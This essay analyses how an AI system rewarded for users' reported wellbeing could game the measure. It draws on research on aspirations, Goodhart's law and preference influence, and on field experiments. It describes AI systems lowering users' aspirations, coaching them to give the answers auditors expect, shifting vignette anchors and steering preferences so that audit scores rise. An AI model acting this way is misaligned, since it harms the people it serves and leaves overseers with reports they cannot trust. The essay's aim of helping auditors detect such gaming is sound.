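# How an AI that optimizes wellbeing could game measures of people's aspirations and reference points

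## What the auditor measures and why it can be gamed

Subjective wellbeing is a person's own judgment of how their life is going. Survey researchers usually measure it with one question, such as "how satisfied are you with your life?", answered on a scale. Economists have studied the answers since the 1970s, largely to find out whether economic growth makes people happier. A wellbeing optimizer is an AI system that its developers train, select or steer to raise a measure of people's wellbeing. Examples would include a coaching chatbot that earns reward when its users report higher life satisfaction and a news feed tuned on a weekly mood survey.

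Satisfaction depends on what people hoped for as well as what they got, so a system can raise a satisfaction score by talking people out of their hopes. An auditor (anyone who has to judge whether a reported gain is real) can guard against this by measuring people's hopes and standards of comparison directly. Any measurement used for that judgment is an audit signal, and developers can end up optimizing against audit signals too.

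### Satisfaction and the gap

An aspiration is the level of income, schooling, status or other outcome that a person hopes to reach. A reference point is the standard against which a person judges their own situation, such as last year's income or the neighbors' house. Economists use both to explain why happiness has not reliably risen with national income over the long run. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how people get used to what they have, so that their standard rises after their income does, and compare themselves with others whose incomes are also rising. It also lists other explanations, including pollution and declining social capital, so changing standards are probably only part of the reason.

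An old example comes from the American army. Infantrymen, whose comrades rarely won promotion, reported more satisfaction than air force men, who rose faster but measured themselves against peers who were rising as well. Graham and Pettinato (2001), in *Frustrated Achievers*, recount this finding from the sociologist Robert Merton, along with a "goal achievement" model in which happiness depends on the gap between aspirations and achievements. In its crudest form the model is a subtraction:

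satisfaction = outcome − aspiration

Take a woman who earns 800 a month and hopes for 1,200. A raise of 200 halves the gap. So does a conversation after which she hopes for only 1,000. Her satisfaction rises by the same amount in both cases, and an auditor who sees only her satisfaction cannot tell which of the two happened. (Real answers also reflect health, marriage, work and the respondent's mood on the day, so nobody should take the subtraction literally.)

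Graham and Pettinato compared people's judgments of their economic progress with their actual economic record. In Peru, they worked with a survey institute that had followed the same households for years, and in 2000 they had usable data on 500 of them. Household spending, their measure of income, had risen by 30% or more since 1991 in 58% of these households. Interviewers also asked people to compare their household's economic situation with that of 10 to 15 years earlier, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Among the households whose spending had risen by 30% or more, 44% said they were worse off and only 30% said they were better off. Among those whose spending had fallen by 30% or more, 23% thought they were better off.

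The skew was stronger in the Russian data, which covered more than 2,000 households between 1995 and 1998, when most of them lost income. Of those whose incomes had at least doubled, 72% judged their progress negatively.

The two economists called people with large gains and negative judgments "frustrated achievers". In Peru these people had almost the same schooling and spending as other households that had moved up, yet they reported much lower satisfaction with their economic situation and their jobs. Reference points are a plausible reason for the difference. Only 9.4% of the frustrated achievers thought they had done better than others in their country, compared with 20.0% of the upwardly mobile who were not frustrated.

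The finding supports the claim that income gains and people's judgments of them can differ widely, but it is weaker evidence that rising aspirations alone cause the difference. The question measured perceived economic progress rather than life satisfaction, although the two went together in the Russian data. The Peruvian question went back to some point between 1985 and 1990, while the spending record for most households began in 1991, so a family could have gained a good deal since 1991 and still have been right to say that it had lived better in 1985. Russian incomes were volatile, so people had reason to doubt that a raise would last. Graham and Pettinato also say that they do not know which way the causation runs, since unhappy people may judge their progress more harshly.

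The "happy peasant" is the opposite case, a very poor person who reports being happy. In VoxEU's *Happy peasants and miserable millionaires*, Carol Graham notes that people in Afghanistan report being as happy as Latin Americans, and that Kenyans are as satisfied with their health care as Americans are. Low expectations could explain such answers, though she allows that a cheerful temperament could too. In the World Bank's *Is happiness an obstacle to economic progress?*, she worries about the effects of adaptation, asking how Guatemalans will ever improve their health care if they are more satisfied with it than Chileans are with theirs.

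### Why an optimizer would find the gap

Aspiration suppression means raising reported satisfaction by lowering what people hope for instead of improving their lives. For an AI system that acts mainly by talking to people or choosing what they see, this is likely to be the easier option. A chatbot cannot raise anyone's wages, but without saying anything false it can suggest that a training course is too risky, praise contentment, or keep bringing up people who have less.

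The Peruvian figures suggest a second pressure in the same direction. If a system had brought about those gains in household spending, and its developers had scored it on how people judged their own progress, it would have looked like a failure with many of the households it helped most. A developer who kept whichever version scored best might well have discarded it for one that produced more happy peasants.

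However, an auditor cannot treat every fall in aspirations as manipulation, because hopes that far exceed opportunity also do harm. Graham and Ruiz Pozuelo, in *Do High Aspirations Lead to Better Outcomes?*, cite a study of Indian families in which very low and overly high aspirations both went with worse schooling results than moderate ones. A good human adviser will sometimes tell a client to aim lower, and the auditor has to distinguish such advice from the suppression of aspirations.

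### What an auditor can ask directly

The most developed instrument is an index of aspirations. Bernard and Taffesse (2014), in *Aspirations*, proposed a set of simple questions covering several areas of life and tested them on Ethiopian data. The areas are income, assets, schooling and social status. A question for the income part might run: "What yearly income would you like to reach?" For status, an interviewer can ask what share of the village the respondent would like to have coming to them for advice. Each respondent also says how much each area matters to them. The index for one person is then

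A = Σ w × (a − m) / s

where the sum runs over the four areas, a is the person's aspiration in an area, m and s are the average and the standard deviation of that aspiration in the sample before any intervention, and w is the weight the person gives to the area. The division by s puts money, years of school and shares of villagers on a common footing.

The personal weights account for differences in what people want, but they also make it possible to game the index. Suppose a man's schooling aspirations are one standard deviation above average, his income aspirations are one below, and his aspirations in the other two areas are average. If he gives each area a weight of one quarter, his index is 0. If an AI persuades him to move the whole income weight to schooling, the index rises to 0.5, even though his aspirations haven't changed.

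An aspiration is what a person hopes to achieve, while an expectation is what they think they can realistically achieve with effort. A girl may hope for a university degree but expect to leave school at sixteen. Graham and Ruiz Pozuelo, who surveyed 400 young people in a poor district of Lima, asked what level of education they would *like* to complete. Asking what level they *think they will* complete would measure expectations instead, so an auditor who switches between the two wordings will be comparing different things. Graham and Ruiz Pozuelo also distinguish aspirations from hope, which they define as optimism about the future without any clear goal or any sense that one's own effort matters. Aspirations in their sense require effort and help to direct it, which is why an auditor cares about them. Usage across the field is looser. *The Power and Roots of Aspirations*, a survey of the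 empirical work, finds no common understanding of how to measure aspirations and warns readers against mistaking one underlying concept for another.

An auditor can also ask less directly, with a question about need: "What is the smallest monthly income your household could live on?" A rising answer suggests a rising standard. Graham and Ruiz Pozuelo preferred direct questions because Bernard and Taffesse had found them more reliable than inferences from needed income. But nobody was trying to steer the respondents in that comparison. If an AI were steering them, questions about need could be more reliable than direct ones, because fewer people will guess what the auditor wants to learn from them.

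Ladder questions come in two kinds. One asks people to picture a ladder from zero to ten, with the best possible life at the top, and say which step they stand on. The other puts the poorest people in the country on the bottom step and the richest on the top. The best-life ladder makes respondents think about their lives as a whole, and in Latin American data that Graham describes for VoxEU, the answers followed income more closely than answers to open happiness questions did. But each respondent has to imagine the best possible life, so someone who can no longer picture a much better life will move up several steps without any change in circumstances. The auditor can check answers on the rich-and-poor ladder more easily, by comparing the chosen step with the household's actual place in the income distribution.

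Anchoring vignettes address a different problem, which is that two people may use the same scale differently. A vignette briefly describes an invented person, whom respondents rate on the scale they use for themselves. One might read, "Ana has steady work and can pay a doctor when her child is ill, but she never manages to save. How satisfied with her life is Ana, from 0 to 10?" If a man rates both his own life and Ana's two points higher than he did a year ago, he has probably changed how he uses the numbers, and the auditor can correct for that.

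### When the check becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that monetary measures broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. The banks had picked quantities with a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship did not survive. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that machine learning meets the law's condition by construction, because training a model simply means adjusting it until a chosen number improves. (Other researchers have since split the law into several distinct failures and modeled them mathematically.)

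One of their cases shows how an extra measure can expose gaming and how that measure might be gamed too. In the 2000s the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by leaving patients in queued ambulances or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but when researchers surveyed patients, the figure was 69%. The survey was informative presumably because hospitals had no reason to influence the answers. If the government had started paying hospitals based on the survey, staff would have had a reason to remind patients as they left how quickly a doctor had seen them.

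A second-order Goodhart effect occurs when an auditor adds a measure to catch gaming of a first measure, and the added measure also fails because someone optimizes against it. Aspiration questions and vignettes could fail this way as soon as they enter the score developers use to judge a wellbeing optimizer. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures because they are harder to game at once than one. Their example is a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. It is much less clear whether the advice applies to a system trained on all seven criteria together.

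Three routes to the second-order effect seem the most likely.

The simplest way to game the aspiration index is to inflate stated aspirations. A stated aspiration is what a person reports when asked, and it may differ from the aspiration that guides what they do. Striving is the effort, time and money they put in. A chatbot that invites its users every week to dream bigger may raise the index while nobody studies an extra hour or saves more money. This can happen even when the users are entirely sincere, because the index records only what they say, and they can state a higher aspiration without striving for it.

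A coached answer is one a person gives because they have learned it is expected, whether or not they believe it. The person's hopes don't have to change, and neither does the way they describe them to friends. Coaching can change answers about satisfaction or needed income just as easily. Something similar may already happen with essay-grading software. Thomas and Uminsky report that one such program gave essays by students from mainland China higher scores than human experts did, possibly because the students had memorized the kind of passages the software scores highly.

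With shifted anchors, the system changes the standard that the auditor uses to correct people's ratings of their own lives. Suppose the auditor has people rate Ana, a person described in a vignette, to adjust for differences in how they use the scale. A news feed then leads them to see Ana's life as harder than they used to, and they rate her a 4 instead of a 6. Their ratings of themselves don't change, but once the auditor corrects those ratings against Ana's lower score, their own lives falsely appear to have improved.

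### Gaming that nobody intended

Ordinary product testing would be enough to produce coached answers, even if no engineer asked for them and no part of the software contained a plan to produce them. Suppose a developer builds forty versions of a coaching app that differ slightly in tone and timing, tries each on a few hundred users, and keeps the version with the best satisfaction scores and the highest aspiration index. In one version, the weekly check-in happens to resemble the auditor's questionnaire. Its users have practiced the answers by the time the auditor calls, so the developer keeps that version. The developer then bases the next forty versions on it, and the resemblance grows a little closer with each round.

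Something like this may have happened at YouTube. Google treated hours watched as a sign of how happy viewers were with what they found. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there cited by Thomas and Uminsky, this ended up favoring conspiracy videos, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying stay longer. This is one former employee's explanation, and watch time is a much cruder measure than an aspiration index. But the mechanism he describes requires only a score and a process that keeps whatever scores well.

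A held-out signal, which is an audit signal the developer doesn't use, has to stay out of selection and tuning as well as training. A developer who never trains on the aspiration index but uses it to choose among finished versions has still optimized the AI for it. An auditor who looks for gaming by searching the code or asking the engineers what they intended could find nothing wrong.

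## What theory predicts when audit measures become targets

Economists have long studied how to pay people whose work is hard to measure, and computer scientists have more recently studied what happens to systems that train on imperfect scores. Neither group was studying wellbeing audits, and each of their results depends on at least one assumption that may not hold for such audits.

### A worked illustration

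A small invented model shows how a system can pass an audit of aspirations. A man has an outcome x = 40, say his income on a scale from 0 to 100, and a true aspiration a = 60. Suppose that

satisfaction = 7 − 0.05 × (a − x)

striving = 0.5 × (a − x)

with satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 and striving in hours per week. The gap is 20, so his satisfaction is 6 and he strives for 10 hours a week. If a chatbot talks him down to an aspiration of 44, the gap shrinks to 4. His satisfaction rises to 6.8 and his striving falls to 2 hours.

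An auditor who suspects this might refuse to credit the gain unless the man still states an aspiration of 60. The chatbot can then help him pass by coaching him to add 16 to his answer.

| Case | Income | True aspiration | Stated aspiration | Satisfaction | Striving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 60 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Aspiration suppression | 40 | 44 | 44 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Suppression with coaching | 40 | 44 | 60 | 6.8 | 2 |
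| Real improvement | 56 | 60 | 60 | 6.8 | 2 |

Measuring his striving would show that something had changed, but not what. He would also be down to 2 hours if his income had really risen to 56, because he would nearly have reached his goal. So the auditor also needs to know his actual income.

Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose each weekly hour of striving adds half a point to the man's income over the following year, so that the gap shrinks by a quarter every year. If he keeps his aspiration of 60, after five years he earns about 55 and reports a satisfaction of 6.76. If the chatbot talks him down to 44, he earns about 43 and reports 6.95. He reports higher satisfaction every year with the lower aspiration, even as the difference in income grows to 12 points.

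### When higher aspirations stop helping

The striving rule is the least realistic part of the model. Under this rule, a man who hoped for an income of 1,000 would spend 480 hours a week striving, but a week has only 168 hours.

A better account comes from Genicot and Ray (2017), in *Aspirations and inequality*. In their model a parent divides a lifetime's income between their own consumption c and an investment that determines their child's wealth z. The parent chooses the split that maximizes

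u(c) + w₀(z) + w₁(max{z − a, 0})

Here u is the parent's enjoyment of consumption, w₀ is the ordinary satisfaction they take in the child's wealth, and w₁ is the extra satisfaction they get only when the child's wealth exceeds the aspiration a.

In effect, the parent chooses between investing enough to beat the aspiration and giving up on it, investing only what they would have invested anyway. While the aspiration is modest, beating it is worth the sacrifice, and a higher aspiration makes the parent invest more. Past some threshold the sacrifice is too great, so the parent gives up and investment drops abruptly. Raising the aspiration further then has no effect, though Genicot and Ray also describe an extension in which investment keeps falling. In the version of the model where they study growth, the threshold depends on the ratio of the aspiration to current wealth, so an aspiration that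 motivates a rich parent can make a poor one give up. *Aspirations and Financial Decisions*, by McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang, reports a field experiment in the Philippines whose results fit this prediction.

A threshold changes what an auditor can conclude in the invented example. Suppose the man gives up once the gap exceeds 30 and then strives for only 3 hours a week. With an aspiration of 75, he is unhappy (5.25) and has given up. A chatbot that talks him down to 60 raises his satisfaction to 6 and his striving to 10 hours, as a good adviser would. A chatbot that talks him down from 60 to 44 also raises his satisfaction, but it cuts his striving. Unless the auditor knows roughly where the threshold is, they can't tell from a fall in aspirations which of these has happened.

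The threshold also makes it risky to reward higher aspirations, even sincere ones. A system that persuades the man to hope for 75 instead of 60 raises his score on an aspiration index while his striving falls from 10 hours to 3.

Genicot and Ray also warn that a person whose aspiration has failed may not name it when a survey interviewer asks what they aspire to, even though that standard led them to their present situation. Such a person would report a low aspiration even if no one had suppressed their aspirations, and an auditor could wrongly blame the AI.

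The assumption most likely to fail in a wellbeing audit is that nobody controls whose incomes people see. Genicot and Ray model aspirations as depending on a person's own income and the incomes around them. People in the model may see only part of the distribution, such as those who live nearby or share their occupation, but nobody controls which part they see. A news feed does so to some extent because it selects whose lives appear on the screen. A wellbeing optimizer could therefore use the feed to change a person's aspirations directly while their income and neighbors stay the same.

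### Thin and thick tails

Coaching and suppression both drive the audit score away from the thing the auditor cares about. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze such discrepancies with a very simple equation:

M = G + ξ

G is the true value of a candidate, M is its measured value, and ξ is the measurement error. The candidates could be versions of a coaching app, with G as the real benefit to users and M as the audit score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the candidates with the highest M and work out whether M and G still rise together among them. The result depends mainly on how often very large errors occur (the tails of ξ).

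If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, so a version with an outstanding score is usually good as well as lucky. Choosing more strictly therefore still tends to find better versions, although the correlation between M and G among the selected versions slowly falls toward zero. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation, a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with G stays informative until the developer is choosing about one version in 50 billion.

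Thick-tailed errors are mostly small but occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use power laws, under which the chance of an error above a given size falls only gradually as the size grows. The correlation can turn negative because, under a power law, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose this excess averages one third of the threshold, true benefits lie between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps only versions that score at least 10. Very few versions will qualify. Those with a benefit of 1 need an error of at least 9, and their errors will average 12, for an average score of 13. Those with no benefit need an error of at least 10, and their errors will average 13.3, which is also their average score. Among the versions kept, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

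El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further selection on M becomes useless and a strong one when it becomes harmful. From the thick-tailed cases they draw a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With an overall correlation ρ between measure and goal, one should not select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the strictest selection the rule allows is about the top 49% by the paper's figure (the formula gives 48.4%). With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. A developer who keeps the best of forty versions is selecting the top 2.5%, which requires about 0.9997. Survey answers are so noisy that any questionnaire is unlikely to come close.

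This rule describes bad cases and doesn't hold for every measure. When true benefits also have thick tails, the harm starts only under much stronger selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, it appears only at about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule would have put the limit at one in 256. If the tail of the true benefits is thicker than the tail of the errors, selection makes M a better guide to G.

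An auditor would therefore want to know whether a wellbeing measure's errors have thin or heavy tails. Moods and misread questions probably produce thin tails, especially after averaging over many users. Coaching could produce heavy ones, because the few versions of an app that happen to rehearse the questionnaire could raise their scores a great deal. The tails also depend on the scale. A question about hoped-for income has no upper limit, so a few absurd answers can dominate the average, whereas errors on a satisfaction scale that stops at 10 can't follow a literal power law.

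The limit at 10 also makes the possible error depend on the true value. Someone whose life deserves a 9 can exaggerate by only one point, while someone whose life deserves a 3 can exaggerate by seven, so the largest errors can occur only where the true value is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume in most of their results that the error is independent of the goal, which is the assumption a wellbeing audit is most likely to violate. Aspiration suppression violates it even more directly, because the same conversation raises the score and harms the person. In the one theorem where they allow the error to depend on the goal, they construct a case in which choosing ever higher values of the measure M drives the expected value of the goal G toward minus infinity.

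They also built a simulation in which an algorithm changes the preferences it is supposed to serve. In each of 100 rounds, a recommender offers a user an item represented by a number. The user says only whether they would have liked a higher or lower number, and the recommender adjusts. The user has an underlying preference, but each item they consume pulls their current preference toward what they have already seen. The developers' test uses the correct underlying preference, and its only error is that it underestimates how strong this pull is.

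El-Mhamdi and Hoang sampled 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed in how far they moved after each answer. The test score and the true score correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, whereas the best available version had a true score of 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, and the result is partly due to the scoring formula. The formula rewards near-exact matches so steeply that one perfect match would earn 100,000 points, more than the best version earned in all 100 rounds. Still, an auditor could plausibly make the same mistake as in the test, knowing what people want today but underestimating how quickly an app will change it.

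Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They first let the two follow a joint normal distribution with any correlation. In the case they call benign, the goal varies more than the error, and selecting for higher M keeps raising the expected value of G even though the correlation between M and G fades to zero among the top candidates.

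The condition about variation matters for wellbeing. In their result, each extra point of M brings on average

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

extra points of G, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance (negative if versions with larger errors tend to do less good). Suppose coaching apps differ little in how much they really help, so that a = 1, but a lot in how much they inflate answers, so that b = 4, and suppose the inflation does harm, with c = −1.5. The expression then equals −0.25, and every point gained on the audit costs users a quarter of a point of real benefit. Thin tails give no protection here. An auditor who could observe the real benefit in a trial would notice, since M and G would be negatively correlated from the start. But the trial has to include the kinds of apps that developers will build once the score matters, and the apps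 that exist beforehand may look much better.

Their thick-tailed case is one constructed example in which large errors go together with small true values. Selecting for high scores in this case drives the expected goal toward zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With one choice of tail, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and with a lighter tail, to a sixteenth. An auditor therefore can't judge the danger from the tail's thickness alone, because it also depends on whether errors inflate scores most for the people who are worst off.

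Optimizing an imperfect score does not necessarily end badly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees, to maximize a proxy for the true reward. As they gradually increased the pressure to maximize the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure is not an estimate for wellbeing apps, because the proxies were random mixtures of the true reward and another reward, and the simulations did not include people answering questions.

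### Effort moves to what earns reward

Errors in a score are not the only source of trouble, because an accurate measure of one task can still ruin another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the state tests in order to improve her own rating.)

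In their basic model, a worker divides effort between one task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. How burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, so putting more into one task leaves less for the other. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and without any care the job is worthless. If the owner pays any bonus for speed, the builder puts all his effort into speed. If the owner pays a fixed fee, the builder still works up to the point where the work becomes unpleasant, and he is willing to divide that effort as the owner prefers. The fixed fee is therefore the best contract, even though the owner could measure speed and the builder would respond to a bonus.

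In an audit, this is a reason not to reward developers for the aspiration index at all if something important, such as striving, remains unmeasured. A fixed payment gives the developer no financial reason to neglect the unmeasured part.

The argument depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the case in which they help each other. Leaving aside the cost of exposing the worker to risk, the best bonus for the measured task is

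B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and the tasks compete, and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5 and working on one makes the other easier.

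It's unclear which case applies to a wellbeing optimizer. Software doesn't get tired, so the usual reason for tasks to compete is missing. But the user's time is limited, and ten minutes spent talking about dreams can't be spent on a job application. However, helping someone pass a course may also raise their stated aspiration, and then rewarding the stated aspiration does less damage. The assumption that people will do some good work without a bonus is also uncertain for AI. It may fit the developer's staff, who can take pride in the product, better than it fits a system shaped mainly by the score.

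The timing of rewards can make the problem worse. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a reward for a step toward a goal prevents the system from ever reaching the goal. The system can either reach the goal for a large reward, followed by a long wait, or stay at an intermediate stage and collect a reward one twentieth as large at every step. Staying earns more on average. An aspiration is an intermediate stage of this kind. Suppose a system earns 100 points once in two years when its user completes a training course, but 5 points every week for the user's high stated aspiration. A system that keeps its user aspiring without completing the course collects 520 points over the two years. This incentive disappears if the auditor credits each aspiration only once or, if it can measure progress, only when some progress follows.

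*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why adding measures can fail if the list remains incomplete. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, a limited resource can increase them, and the system's reward depends on only some of them. Any resource still going to an omitted attribute could raise a rewarded one, so a system that optimizes hard enough reduces the omitted attributes to their minimum. Under the theorem's conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete reward eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, if an audit covers satisfaction and aspirations but omits friendships, a system that controls its user's free hour each evening would have no reason to leave any of it for friends.

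The outlook improves if the person can regularly revise the reward as they see how the resource is being used. An auditor could similarly add friendships to the survey once they begin to suffer, but would have to notice the damage before it becomes irreversible.

The theorem may be too pessimistic about a wellbeing audit, since the attributes might not compete for the same resource (a better job can bring friends) and an omitted attribute may not be very bad even at its minimum. But it is also too optimistic, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that rewarded attributes actually increase. Coaching breaks that assumption, so adding a question to the audit doesn't guarantee that the person gets more of what the question is meant to measure.

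*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable system will cause catastrophe by maximizing a reward, unless that reward carries an astronomical amount of information about what people value. It also shows that, for any amount of information, some reward improves on the present situation if the system's capabilities are limited enough. If something similar holds for wellbeing, an audit that worked well for one chatbot offers little assurance about a much more persuasive successor. Even for a limited system, the second result guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and an auditor's questionnaire may not be that reward.

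### When the system can change the judge

In all of these models except the recommender simulation, what counts as good for a person stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change it. One of its examples is close to aspiration suppression. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, which trains to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to change her habits. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

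The formal model adds a cognitive state to the usual description of a decision problem. This state covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at each moment, and it determines how they evaluate what the system does. The system's actions can change it. For example, a user called Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and rates an attempt to show him one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two rounds and positive after three, so over any horizon longer than two rounds, the policy with the highest total is to convert him.

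Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible states and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average rating after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. In the invented model, the man's satisfaction rises as soon as his aspiration falls, so a system wouldn't need to plan far ahead. Shortening the planning horizon can remove some incentives to influence people, but it can also make the system ignore delayed harms. For example, a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait even if it destroys the user's trust later.

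An auditor could remove the chatbot's incentive to suppress aspirations by judging everything by the person's original preferences. If the auditor scores the man with an income of 40 against his original aspiration of 60, his satisfaction stays at 6 whatever the chatbot persuades him to hope for. But this method also gives the chatbot no credit for helping the man who hoped for 75 and gave up. Carroll and colleagues adapt another objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

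Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, including the person's final preferences and the preferences they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to using final preferences, because people rate a response after it has had a chance to persuade them. Every objective either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be of much use. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

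They also point out that the same mathematics can describe harmful and welcome influence. If Bob's story were about education instead of conspiracy theories, many readers would approve of the change, even though the numbers could be the same. An auditor therefore can't tell from ratings alone whether a lower aspiration is the result of suppression or good advice, so someone has to judge which influences are legitimate.

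Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the AI does nothing, and this baseline may be hard to find in a wellbeing audit. For a coaching app, a randomized trial can supply one by showing how aspirations develop among people without the app. The comparison may fail for a news feed that most of a town uses, because people without the feed still compare themselves with neighbors who have it. If the feed lowers the neighbors' aspirations, it may also lower the control group's, and the trial would then underestimate the effect.

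In their model, each rating also accurately reflects the person's current state. Alice really is satisfied at the end, and Bob really does want more conspiracy theories. But if a man has learned to answer "60" while hoping for 44, his answer describes neither his old aspiration nor his new one. An auditor who had decided which of a person's preferences should count would still have to find out what those preferences are.

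## Field experiments on raising stated aspirations

An auditor who treats stated aspirations as evidence of a good result assumes that people with higher aspirations will also do more to achieve them. Economists have tested this fairly directly by running programs meant to raise poor people's aspirations and checking, months or years later, whether participants worked, saved and invested more. Participants did so in Kenya and in one part of Ethiopia. In the Philippines, they set higher savings goals but saved no more and invested less.

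### Big goals in the Philippines

McKenzie and colleagues worked with a microfinance lender (one that makes small loans to poor entrepreneurs) in Sorsogon province. Most of its clients were women with tiny businesses, such as raising livestock or selling fish and baked goods. The clients belonged to 190 borrowing groups, and the researchers randomly assigned each group to an aspirations course, an ordinary financial education course, both or neither. They analyzed results for 2,464 clients they had interviewed before the courses and about two years after.

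The lender's loan officers taught the aspirations course in eight one-hour sessions, one at every fourth weekly meeting. Participants talked about what stopped them from saving, described their dreams and listed steps toward them. The last session was about positive thinking and "thinking rich". On one slide they read that people with small dreams see only barriers, whereas a big dream overcomes them. In the groups that took only this course, the typical client attended seven of the eight sessions.

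The table gives the average for clients in groups with neither course and the estimated change due to each course. Amounts are in pesos (about 42 to the dollar), except in the last row. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome two years later | Average with neither course | Aspirations course | Financial education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings goals for education | 14,753 | +7,116* | −1,202 |
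| All savings goals | 29,643 | +5,372 | −266 |
| Savings with this lender (lender's records) | 5,619 | −465 | −319 |
| Debt to all lenders (survey) | 11,262 | −1,734* | −338 |
| Debt to this lender (lender's records) | 9,318 | −1,257 | −272 |
| Business investment over six months (survey) | 1,692 | −630* | −92 |
| Sense of control over one's finances (score) | 41.8 | −0.78* | −0.58* |

Savings goals for education, the most common reason for saving, rose by almost half. Total savings goals also rose, but the rise could be due to chance in this comparison. Among clients who took only the aspirations course, total goals were 39% higher, a statistically significant difference. The average client had saved about 5% of their goal, and only 10 clients had reached it.

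The course did not increase savings. It cut debt by 15% and business investment by 37%. The investment figure is imprecise, since the standard error implies a decrease of between about 3% and about 71%.

People who have sat through eight sessions on saving may want to please an interviewer, so McKenzie and colleagues checked most of these results against savings and loan balances from the lender's accounts. For savings, the two sources agreed almost perfectly. Clients understated their loans, reporting an average of 7,842 pesos when the accounts showed 9,318. But the estimated effect of the course on these loans was nearly the same in both sources, a decrease of 1,202 pesos in the survey and 1,257 in the accounts (the second is significant only at the 10% level). The accounts do not cover business investment, so the 37% fall is based only on clients' own reports. However, a client who wanted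 to impress the interviewer would probably have exaggerated her investment, so this bias is unlikely to explain the fall.

The accounts also helped test whether clients had saved a lot after the course and then spent it before the second interview. In the first five months after the course, clients who had taken it held on average only 40 pesos more in savings than the others. They weren't borrowing less during those months either. The gap in debt appeared later, which counts against the idea that they had decided to save by cutting back on loans, although the change over time could be due to chance.

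McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the clients became frustrated. The clients set ambitious goals without changing their spending, fell far short, and then lost interest in investing. This fits Genicot and Ray's prediction that people give up on aspirations too far out of reach. The course taught clients that wealth depends on their own actions, but it may also have weakened their belief in this.

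There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The researchers did not measure frustration. Clients who received no training also saved only about 5% of their goals, so falling far short was normal even without encouragement to aim higher. The financial education course reduced clients' sense of control almost as much as the aspirations course did, without raising their goals, so missed goals can't be the only reason for that loss. Borrowing less may not even have been bad for the clients, since their loans cost the equivalent of 48% a year.

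None of these doubts affects the result that matters most for an audit. Two years after the course, clients stated higher goals, at least for education, and there was no sign of more effort to reach them in what they saved, borrowed or invested. (McKenzie and colleagues measured striving in money, so their results leave open whether anyone worked longer hours.)

### The inverted U

If people invest more as their aspirations rise but give up when they are too high, a graph of investment against aspirations should look like an upside-down U. McKenzie and colleagues cite several economists who found this shape in surveys. Bloem (2021) found it for income aspirations and investment, Janzen and colleagues (2017) for aspirations and saving, and Ross (2019) for the jobs people hoped for and their investment in education.

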